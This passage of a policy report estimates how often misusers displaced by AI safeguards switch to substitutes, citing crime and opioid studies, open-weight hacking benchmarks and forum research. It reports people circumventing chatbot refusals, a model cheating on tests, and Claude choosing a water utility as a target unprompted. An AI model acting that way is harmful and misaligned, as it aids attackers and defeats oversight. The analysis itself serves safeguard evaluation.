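*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, found some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, or 55 percent. That result is quite different from Guerette and Bowers's, but CREST counted a study if it found any displacement at all, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately, and a single study may contain many. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of 33 studies and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is shaky because researchers looked for diffusion in far fewer studies and may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

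The strongest evidence against this consensus comes from Bogotá. In 2016 the city's police increased patrols on some of its most dangerous streets from 90 minutes a day to almost 180 for eight months. Researchers chose at random which of 1,919 high-crime streets would get extra patrols, extra cleaning and repairs, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found modest improvements on the treated streets and more crime nearby, especially property crime. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 percent. The summary *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, by J-PAL, a network that runs randomized trials, adds that homicides and rapes may have fallen by 5 percent across the city, though this result is uncertain. If it is right, harm fell by more than the number of crimes did.

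### Why displacement is hard to detect

Bogotá also shows how easily a study can miss displacement. Earlier studies had mostly checked for it within about 150 meters. Blattman and colleagues checked out to 250 meters, an area with more than 77,000 streets, although only 756 streets had received extra patrols or services. One additional crime for every hundred nearby streets would add 770 crimes, enough to cancel a reduction of one crime on every treated street. Comparing a few neighboring streets before and after would not reveal such a small change. A finding of "no significant displacement" can therefore mean that crime did not move, or that it spread too thinly to detect.

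Most of the research also looks only at switching from one place to another. In Guerette and Bowers' review, only 5 percent of the checks concerned a move to a different time of day or week, and 14 percent a move to a different target. Displacement appeared in 36 percent of the time checks and 33 percent of the target checks, compared with 23 percent of the location checks. A blocked AI user who turns to another model is changing tools, which researchers have rarely measured well. One evaluation that did so followed a scheme to close off the backs of houses. Burglars eventually broke in from the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

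Short evaluations can miss later displacement. The Bogotá trial lasted eight months, and many evaluations are shorter. Within a year or two of the OxyContin reformulation, a researcher could have seen the rise in heroin deaths but not the fentanyl deaths that followed. Changes that would have happened anyway, such as rising unemployment in Britain, can also look like displacement or hide it.

This problem is worse for AI. Cities have crime reports from nearby streets, but misuse of a model on someone's own computer goes unreported unless a victim, a bank or the police later trace the harm back to the model. The crime reviews are therefore good evidence that full displacement is not inevitable, but weak evidence for any exact value of $d$.

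### What predicts switching

Differences between the gas, crime and opioid cases help explain their results. People switch more often when they want the outcome badly and for a long time, when switching takes little money or skill, when the substitute is readily available and does the same job, and when they know about it. People who misuse AI differ from people who misused OxyContin on each of these factors, and some of the differences make switching more likely while others make it less likely.

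Blocked misuse seems more likely to move elsewhere when the motive is strong and lasting. Blattman and colleagues suggest that property crime moved in Bogotá because thieves have a lasting motive, whereas more police on a street may permanently prevent a crime of passion. But even thieves often give up. When researchers in the 1980s asked burglars what they did after something stopped them, 43 percent said they would look for another target, and some took it as bad luck and went home for the day. A person dependent on opioids can't give up for the day, because withdrawal brings the need back within hours.

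Most people who misuse AI have no such need. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel message about a former partner may lose interest by the next morning. But a gang that makes its living from fraud has as steady a motive as a thief, and a person obsessed with an attack may keep trying for months.

A heroin user has to find a dealer, pay, and risk arrest and overdose again for every few doses. Police, a shortage or a change of heart can interrupt the habit at each purchase. The user of an open-weight model has to spend time or money only once, to get a copy without safeguards working, and can then use it as often as his computer allows.

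Suppose setting up the unguarded model costs a user $c$, and each of the $n$ attempts he plans to make with it is worth $v$ to him. Switching is worthwhile if $n \cdot v > c$. If the set-up takes an evening that he values at \$100, and each attempt is worth \$5, he needs to plan more than 20 attempts. A professional will therefore switch, but a one-off misuser usually won't. Heroin users pay again at every purchase, so planning to use more does not make the next dose cheaper. Downloadable models therefore widen the gap between casual and committed misusers, and once a committed user has switched, improving the first model's refusals will not bring him back.

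**Closeness of the substitute.** For street crime, a close substitute is mostly one that is nearby. Prostitutes who worked around a London park told researchers that they had stopped after a police crackdown because the next suitable area was too far away. Switching between AI models takes only a few clicks, so the second model's ability to do the job matters more. Heroin could replace OxyContin for almost any user, since both are opioids and heroin was often cheaper. Whether one AI model can replace another depends more on the task. A weak unguarded model can write a convincing scam email about as well as a strong one, but it may be useless for finding a new flaw in well-defended software. An evaluator should expect a higher $d$ for the scam email, even when the same person asks for both.

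**Knowledge of the substitute.** Offenders mostly know the places near their homes and workplaces and the routes between them, and a thief who looks elsewhere faces unfamiliar risks. Opioid users in 2010 often knew somebody who used heroin, and the reformulation did less harm where heroin was scarce. Many casual AI users know one or two chatbots by name and have never heard of an open-weight model. This lack of knowledge may not keep them from switching for long, because a working recipe posted on a forum can reach thousands of people in a day.

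An offender who doesn't know where the extra patrols stop may also avoid the next street, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Similarly, a user whom one chatbot refuses may assume that all of them will refuse, or worry that the company has reported him. If this were common, a safeguard would also prevent attempts on other models, and an evaluator would have to add that benefit to $Nh(1 - ds)$. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots than for patrols, since trying a second chatbot takes a minute and carries little risk.

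### Limits of the opioid comparison

Even if the same share of people switch, the resulting harm can differ between opioids and AI models, because heroin was deadlier than the pill it replaced, while unguarded models have often been weaker than the closed models they replaced.

That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, because a user who downloaded a mediocre one last year can replace it with a better one for free. The opioid market also changed when fentanyl arrived. In both cases, an estimate made soon after the safeguard is introduced goes out of date and tends to be too optimistic. For AI, the figures for $d$ and $s$ need a date and should be rechecked whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

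### People who never start

Besides affecting people who already want to misuse something, blocked access can keep others from starting. Caulkins and Humphreys (2020), in *Preventing opioid misuse and addiction*, argue that people find it easier to do without a drug they can't get than to resist one within reach. In the 1970s, many Americans outside the cities had nowhere to buy heroin, which protected even those who would have been tempted.

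The argument holds even if existing users switch drugs. Closing a pill mill may drive some customers to heroin or fentanyl, and Caulkins and Humphreys want officials to link them to treatment. But the closure also means fewer new people become dependent. When the US Veterans Health Administration cut long-term opioid prescribing, more than 90 percent of the reduction came from having fewer new long-term patients.

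They apply this to reformulated pills as well, citing a 2018 model. In that model, pills that are harder to misuse raise opioid deaths somewhat for about five years, because some users move to heroin. After that, the pills prevent more deaths than they cause, because fewer new patients become addicted. But Powell and Pacula found no such gain by 2017. Their study does not directly test the model, because the model looked ahead from a later date and covered reformulated opioids in general. Still, an evaluator should not assume that the long-run gain will arrive.

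Someone might idly ask a chatbot to help with a fraud, get a refusal and drop the idea. The developer's logs would record one blocked attempt, but if the first fraud had worked, that person might have gone on to commit dozens. An evaluator with evidence of this pattern should include the later attempts in $N$, which makes safeguards against novices look considerably better.

The benefit depends on how easily a beginner can find the unprotected version. Caulkins and Humphreys warn that if a tamper-resistant pill is sold alongside the original, dishonest doctors and patients may keep seeking the original, while conscientious patients get the new one. Refusals in a popular chatbot can work better, because a beginner is likely to try that chatbot first. Once an unguarded model is just as easy to find and use, beginners lose most of that protection.

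### Starting ranges for $d$

No study has measured $d$ for all the main kinds of AI misuser, so the ranges below are judgments that draw on the cases above. Those cases measure different things. The gas figures of 0.1 to 0.5 are values of $d \cdot s$ in deaths, the burglars' 43 percent is based on what offenders said they would do, and the Bogotá results suggest a share near 1 for property crime. The ranges apply to refusals and filters on a strong closed model in late 2026, over the year after the block.

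An evaluator should run the calculation at both ends of the range for each group. If the safeguard looks worthwhile at one end and useless at the other, the next step is to collect evidence on what blocked users do.

| Type of misuser | Starting range for $d$ (judgment) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive user, acting in anger or out of curiosity | 0.05–0.25 | The wish often fades before the user finds another tool |
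| Opportunist, such as someone trying a first small fraud | 0.2–0.5 | Set-up rarely pays for a few attempts, but another chatbot is easy to try |
| Novice with a lasting aim, such as planning an attack | 0.4–0.8 | The wish persists, but the user may lack the skill to get an unguarded model working |
| Habitual abuser, such as someone who keeps making sexual images of other people | 0.6–0.9 | Many attempts repay the set-up, and online groups share tools |
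| Professional criminal | 0.8–0.95 | Steady income from crime, and contacts who know the substitutes |
| State-backed group | 0.9–1 | Money, skilled staff and the means to run its own models |

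## List the substitutes and measure how good they are

The starting ranges for $d$ rest partly on guesses about what blocked users can switch to. An evaluator can replace some of those guesses with measurements after choosing one narrowly defined harm, such as breaking into a small company's computers to extort money. "Cybercrime" is too broad because the best substitute differs from one crime to the next.

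### The inventory

The evaluator then lists everything a blocked user could turn to for that harm:

- open-weight models in the form their developers released
- unguarded copies of those models
- other companies' closed models with looser safeguards
- resold accounts, including accounts on the service that refused him
- ready-made tools, such as chatbots that criminals sell to each other, or hacking software that involves no AI
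- web search, and the manuals and forums it leads to

Each entry gets four scores. Capability, the $r$ in the formula for the severity ratio, is how often the substitute completes the task divided by how often the protected product would complete it with its safeguards off. Cost includes money and set-up time, and skill is what the user has to know already. Both mainly affect $d$. Exposure to detection is the chance that somebody notices the misuse and steps in.

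The earlier formula for $s$ assumed that nobody watches the substitute, but a rival company can watch its own service. If it cuts short a share $m'$ of the attempts, and the original developer would have cut short a share $m$, then

$$s = \frac{r(1 - m')}{1 - m}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and the original developer would have stopped a quarter of the attempts. Then $s$ is 0.9 if the substitute is a rival's closed model with equally good monitoring, and 1.2 if it is an unguarded model of the same ability.

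A blocked user will take the best substitute that he knows about and can manage to use, so the evaluator needs to find that substitute for each type of misuser rather than average over the whole list, which wouldn't reflect any user's options.

Some substitutes on the list may run on the protected model itself. In June 2026, researchers at ThreatDown, which sells security software, examined websites that offer AI to criminals. They reported in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* that most of these sites sold jailbroken access to a mainstream model, resold ordinary access at a markup, or took the customer's money and vanished. Models that criminals had trained themselves were very rare. So when a developer improves its model's refusals, the criminal products that run on that model also get worse, and an evaluator who counts them as independent alternatives will overestimate $d$. Banning one account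 does not have this effect, because a reseller can open another.

### How to measure a capability lag

Capability is the hardest of the four scores to establish. Most of the published evidence comes in the form of a capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what closed models could already do. Let $S(t)$ be the best score that any open-weight model has reached by date $t$, and let $T(S)$ be the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached that score. The lag is

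$$L(t) = t - T(S(t))$$

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index of general ability 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out. Raschka's release-day figures for major models since 2024 range from 64 to 175 days, but the average lag over a year is longer because it includes the days between releases, when a safeguard also has to work.

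Raschka points out that a developer may have reached the same scores earlier with a private model. This matters little for displacement, because blocked users never had access to that model.

An open model can lag closed models by only a few months and still be well below the best of them in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on one index, level with a closed OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

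An evaluator can convert a lag of $L$ months into $r$ by comparing how often the best closed model from $L$ months ago would finish the job with how often today's best closed model would. The lag matters only for jobs that older models often fail at, and writing scam emails isn't one of them.

### Hacking ability, July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested particular skills such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for security workers with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three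 to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran a longer test on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, named "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even then.

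From both tests together, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network test less weight because AISI has only a few such simulated networks, and because a model that stalls could be weak at either hacking or long-term planning.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A network run of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write, and companies charge for) cost about \$85 with either Claude model, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost \$6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost \$0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight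 models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind, and its general ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about six months behind. CAISI combines its tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

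$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI sets the scale so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points below the task's difficulty would therefore solve it about one time in eleven.

### One model, four values of $r$

AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest closed US models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. That is the right comparison for $r$, which concerns what the protected product could have done for a user if it hadn't refused.

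One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks about flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit (working code that takes advantage of it) and scores points for each stage it reaches. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average score of the US models.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed US models | Ratio |
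|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 0.15 |
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The ratios range from 0 to 0.6, and any of them could be used as $r$. An evaluator should choose the measure closest to the harm. An extortionist who gets halfway through a company's network may have nothing to sell, so completed attacks are a better measure than completed steps.

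Counting completed attacks can also make a substitute look worse than it is, because a user can try again. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, a dozen runs have about a 70% chance of at least one success, the same as a single run of a model that succeeds 70% of the time. At the \$46 per run that AISI paid for GLM-5.2, a dozen runs would cost about \$550, which is small compared with most ransoms. Retrying works only if the failed runs go unnoticed. Nobody monitors the simulated network, but a real company might lock the attacker out after the first attempt.

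### GLM-5.3 and the later estimates

In July, AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would catch up with the big advances made in April by two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the two April models.

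Lee and Barry work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and used its index of hacking ability. The index combines about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They list Mythos Preview at 165 and the two best closed models in October at 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

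Other tests of GLM-5.3 produced mixed results. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 did better in a test closer to real attacks. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), it built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly \$1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

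### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement between these figures disappears once they all use the same dates.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag | Date counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | Release, June 2026 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months | Release, June 2026 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | Release |
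| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, combined tests | About 4 months | Release, June 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | Release, June 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined tests | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Release, November 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |

Lee and Barry's figure looks longer than AISI's, but AISI counted to the model's release, while Lee and Barry counted to the day they wrote. If GLM-5.3's lag behind the closed models of April is counted to the end of August, when its weights were due, it would be four to five months, about the same as GLM-5.2's.

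The lag also depends on the ability being measured. AISI found a longer lag on the 32-step attack than on short tasks, so an evaluator should expect open-weight models to be weaker at work that takes many steps. AISI also says its results imply nothing about other abilities, so an evaluator cannot use the lag in hacking to estimate the lag in biology. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag in general ability of four months since January 2026. The same organization estimated about three months in October 2025, so general ability shows no sign of the narrowing that AISI found in hacking.

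Public tests can make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished software test it was well below the older Opus 4.6. Easy tests can also hide differences. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1, but on the unpublished software test they scored 42 and 61.

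How researchers run a model also affects its score. According to the same LessWrong post, outside companies often host open-weight models for testers, and poor hosting may make the gap look bigger than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's results on two tests. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

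### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers deliberately included a route through it, and the attacker starts inside. Kimi K3's one complete run therefore shows that the model can attack a small, badly defended network on its own once somebody has given it access, but the run is little evidence of whether it could attack a bank's network.

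A model can also get correct answers by cheating, as GLM-5.3 sometimes did when Irregular tested it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Sanabria (2026), a security analyst, argues in the essay *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are far simpler than most test challenges, because criminals want easy money. They still earn enough from flaws that are years old, and Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of new ones. If Sanabria is right, Kimi K3's failure to build a full exploit for Chrome hardly affects its value to someone extorting small companies, though the failure would matter much more to a group trying to break into a government ministry.

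In most of these tests the model works alone, so the scores do not show how much a user's skill adds. ThreatDown describes an attacker with no knowledge of industrial control systems who used Claude and GPT models against several Mexican government organizations in early 2026. Claude identified the control system of a water utility in Monterrey as a target without being asked. The break-in failed, but the attacker relied on the models' expertise to get that far. As open-weight models gain the same ability, the lag will shrink and users will need less skill to use a substitute.

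### How often open-weight models refuse

A blocked user who tries an open-weight model may not need a copy with its safeguards removed. Refusals hardly interfered with AISI's testing of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the exploits or attacks in the joint assessment.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten exploit-building tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so someone could get more help from a modified copy than these results show.

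SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result agrees with the government testers' results.

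For a user whom Claude has refused, an open-weight model that is six months behind but will answer him may be more useful than the best model. The lag is measured by what models can do with their safeguards off, so it doesn't account for whether a model will refuse him.

### Counting unguarded models

Anyone who needs a model without refusals can find one on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026 ThreatDown's researchers searched it for models whose publishers labelled them "uncensored", "unfiltered" or something similar. They found 6,644, which together were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. About 4,300 of them had appeared in the twelve months to June 2026. Publishers added 672 in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026.

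ThreatDown counted thousands of models and millions of downloads, not the "Millions of malicious models" in its heading, and neither figure measures malice. The publishers chose the labels themselves, and ThreatDown does not report testing whether the models answer everything. Many of the models may be versions of the same few originals. One person may download several, and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. People also want these models for lawful purposes, such as writing violent fiction or studying malware. Nobody knows what share of the downloads led to a crime.

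Downloads could also understate misuse. One download can be used for any number of attempts, and people share copies outside Hugging Face. The count excludes models that refused little when first released. An evaluator can use the figures as evidence that unguarded models are easy to find, which is relevant to $d$, but not as a value for $N$ or a measure of harm.

Many of these models are small enough to run on a home computer, and their size puts them further behind the best closed models. *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 Epoch AI finding that models able to run on a good consumer graphics card matched the best closed models of up to a year before. Running a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes specialized servers. People who can rent servers, and accept that the rental company may notice them, therefore face a shorter lag than people who want to keep everything at home.

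### A completed inventory

For extortion of small companies, the list of substitutes might look like this in December 2026. The scores are judgments that draw on the evidence above, and they assume the safeguarded model is a strong closed one.

| Substitute | Capability | Cost | Skill needed | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model as released | High, a few months behind | Low, often under \$50 for a long run | Moderate | Low, but hosting companies may notice |
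| Unguarded copy on a home computer | Medium, up to a year behind | Free, apart from the computer | Moderate | Almost none |
| Looser closed model | High | Low | Low | Moderate, since the company can close the account |
| Resold account on the protected product | Same as the protected product, refusals included | Above the normal price | Low | Moderate, since the developer still sees the requests |
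| Criminal chatbot | Uncertain, and some are fake | \$50 a week for one example | Low | Low to moderate, since the underlying service may notice |
| Hacking software and web search | Enough for old, unrepaired flaws | Mostly free | High | Low |

A professional gang would probably choose the substitute in the first row or keep using the tools in the last row. Small companies often leave old flaws unrepaired, so $r$ for this gang is likely to be close to 1 even though the open-weight model is months behind. A beginner would be more likely to try the looser closed model, which needs no set-up. $r$ is also high for him, but the company running that model can still cut him off. If the target were a well-defended bank, the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that $r$ would be much lower for both the gang and the beginner, and the evaluator would need a separate table.

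## Estimate how many misusers switch

The inventory of substitutes lists where blocked users could go, but not how many go there. Nobody has followed a group of blocked users from one AI model to the next. The evidence on cybercrime is indirect and comes from criminals' conversations, files some left behind, and reports from the companies that banned them. For sexual images made without consent, researchers also have counts from before and after a site closed or a company tightened its rules, because much of this abuse happens in public.

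### What cybercriminals tell each other

The best study of what criminals say to each other about AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million cybercrime forum posts for AI terms and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. Two people then read about 3,200 of these threads. They chose 600 at random, across forums, dates and topics, and a language model selected the rest as discussions of coding with AI. The model's selections alone would have been misleading, because such discussions were a small part of what forum members said about AI.

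Until late 2024, sellers on most of the big forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly free of safeguards and trained for crime. Forum members were curious, but mostly they asked for free access or complained that the code didn't work unless an expert fixed it. The apparent developers of one product withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From early 2024, members turned to discussing how to get mainstream chatbots to drop their refusals. By the end of that year they were finding this harder, and methods that worked usually stopped working within days. They then began discussing open-weight models that run offline, where a method keeps working because no company can update the model. Members found these models much worse than the mainstream ones, slower, and demanding on hardware.

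Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards create enough difficulty for beginners to keep them from using AI for crime on a large scale. But $d$ depends on whether the crime goes ahead, even without AI. The forums are full of free or cheap ready-made attack scripts, and beginners got more out of these than out of AI coding tools. A beginner who gives up on a chatbot and runs an old script has switched to a substitute. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many beginners did this and how many gave up on the crime.

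Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026 and read 575 of them. By then Claude had become a common tool on the forums, mostly for ordinary business programming. No model has a reason to refuse such requests, so they are not among the $N$ blocked attempts. Getting around refusals was still a major concern for forum users, and their methods were becoming more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the companies' defenses were working fairly well. More sellers were also offering fake access to Claude.

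The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups and the more serious gangs. People with a method that works may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that such a method would have produced a trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier methods did, and they found almost none. That is a fair argument about beginners, who learn in public, but it is weaker for professionals, who can sell to people they already know.

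### Signs of a stronger shift

ReliaQuest (2026) reported in June that criminals now prefer uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum members said these models are weaker than the best closed ones but more predictable, that they run privately, and that no provider can cut them off in the middle of a job. One member called the GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Hughes and colleagues saw a shift in the same direction. But ReliaQuest made the claim in a press release, without saying how many posts it had read or what share favored open models, and it sells security software to worried companies.

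In August, Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reported on a large number of logs it had collected from people using AI coding tools for criminal work. These tools record the user's requests on the computer where they run. Talos found safeguards had stopped very little. In one case, a model refused and the user moved to an uncensored version, which finished the task. This is a clear case of displacement, and the only one Talos describes.

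In these logs, users' skill mattered more than the model's refusals. Experts built sophisticated attack tools, while novices ended up with programs that worked badly and that they could not improve. One novice wanted software to flood websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model built a basic version before it began to object, then resisted nearly every request to repair or extend it. Talos counts this as a failure of the safeguard because the tool existed. But the user could neither fix the tool nor easily use it, which is the kind of friction Hughes and colleagues describe.

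The logs are also a biased sample. They survive only where someone carelessly left them, and most come from people who were still using a commercial AI service. People who gave up after a refusal, or who moved to an offline model months earlier, are much less likely to appear in them.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people with criminal aims try a closed model. It refuses 60 and gives the other 40 what they want. Of the 60, 20 download an open-weight model, 20 use ready-made scripts instead and 20 give up.

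- Logs like those Talos collected would come mainly from the 40, and the safeguards would appear to do nothing.
- A company that looked for criminals' favorite models, as ReliaQuest did, would hear from the 20 who had downloaded one.
- A researcher reading ordinary threads would find complaints from all 60, and would conclude that refusals are a serious obstacle.

All three would be right about the people they had observed. In this example $d$ is 40/60, or 0.67, but an evaluator who forgot about the scripts would put it at 0.33. The 40 users whom the model never refused affect $N$ but not $d$. Most of what Talos found is therefore about $N$, since a safeguard that rarely refuses can't displace many people.

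In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take technical skill and computing power to run. ReliaQuest's forum members prefer open models for work that closed models refuse. Both can be true if most of a criminal's requests are harmless in themselves, so closed models answer them.

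Some people have certainly switched to unguarded models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classed a quarter of them, about 410, as explicitly malicious. Nobody knows how many of their makers had first tried a closed model, so the figure can't be used to calculate a displacement share.

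### What AI companies can and cannot see

A company that bans misusers knows what they asked for, sometimes in great detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains two signs of switching, both within Anthropic's own service.

One is the theft of API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into companies, took their API keys, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A ban does little to stop someone who can take over a paying customer's access, and his requests appear under the customer's name until somebody notices the theft.

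The other sign is that Anthropic found malicious use of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce those two models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Some misusers may have settled for a weaker model from the same company, which would make Opus a substitute for Fable. But Anthropic could also have found no misuse because Fable was new or because it failed to detect the misuse. The cases are a selection of the most notable ones, so we can't calculate a rate from them either way.

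A larger set of Anthropic's data has similar limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. Only 54 of them (6.5 percent) had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. The rest may never have got that far, or they may have done that part by hand or with another model, which Anthropic's records would not show.

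Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. They interpret the rise mainly as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, and allow that better detection may have contributed. Displacement could produce the same rise. If refusals drove beginners away, the remaining users would be more dangerous on average, even if none of them had changed. For example, if there were 67 low-risk and 33 higher-risk accounts in the first half and 41 of the low-risk users then left, the higher-risk share would rise to 33 out of 59, or 56 percent.

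OpenAI's reports have the same limitation, as the refused insults against Li Ying showed. Anthropic shares information with other AI companies, and the companies could in principle compare records to catch people who move from one closed model to another. This would not catch people who move to a model on their own computer, the switch that matters most for $s$.

### Sexual images: the substitutes were there first

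People who make sexual images of others without consent have had good substitutes for years, because open image models such as Stable Diffusion have been free to download since 2022. A few photographs are enough to make a small add-on file that adapts one of these models to a person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a steep rise in such files in August 2024, when a stronger open model, Flux, came out. Researchers have since counted nearly 35,000 add-ons made to reproduce real people.

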